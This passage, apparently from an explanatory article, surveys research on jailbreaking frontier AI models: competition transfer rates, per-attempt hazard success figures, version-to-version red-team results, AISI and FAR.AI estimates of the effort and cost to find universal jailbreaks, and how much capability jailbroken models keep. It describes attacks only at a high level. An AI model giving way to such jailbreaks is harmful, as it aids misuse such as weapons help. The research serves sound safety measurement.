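The percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and real attackers often lack this information. Participants also reused what worked, and four of them each supplied a family of nearly identical successful attacks. Because the attempts were far from independent, the usual formulas for statistical error would make the rates look more precise than they are.

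In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that beat a robust model are rare, but they seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, so they may be especially valuable for training. Dziemian and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on them.

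Newer models still fail in tests like this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which ran the competition, reports how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

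A good result may also not hold after the next update. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the overall attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, partly because Fable 5.1 answered more of the test prompts. The update more than halved one type of child-safety failure under the study's strongest search, but the success rate of attacks that rely on a single persuasive message rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The study's campaigns to disguise requests, totaling 50,000 attempts, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer who had tried only those would have missed most of the problem.

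### The rising cost of an attack

Even if every model eventually fails, repeatedly searching for failures and training on them can still be worthwhile because it makes failures harder to find. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore the resources an attack requires, arguing that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of computers can break it in a day. That is the right standard against a well-funded attacker, but many people who might misuse a model have little money, skill or patience, and a day's work may be enough to stop them.

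Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

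In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. Davies attributed the improvement in robustness mainly to effort and investment, not to more capable models.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of jailbreaking four leading models and reports a more than hundredfold spread. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure comes from a search that found nothing, so a cheaper attack that FAR.AI didn't try may exist.

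The method in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) assumes an attacker who works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks, drops unpromising ones early, and pays for each query. The cost falls if more of the candidates work, but ten variations on one technique count for less than ten separate techniques. A model's security therefore depends on both the number and the diversity of the failures that remain.

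Attacks also took more compute in Go, but not at every level of search. When the defended program searched little, the separate attacker learned to beat it sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat undefended KataGo. When the program searched more, the attack became much harder, and the attacker's training stalled after about 1,400 GPU-days with a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 search steps.

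Making jailbreaks hard to find protects a model less if the attacker has to search only once. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or publish it, and the jailbroken model remains useful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and measured the drop in their performance on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.
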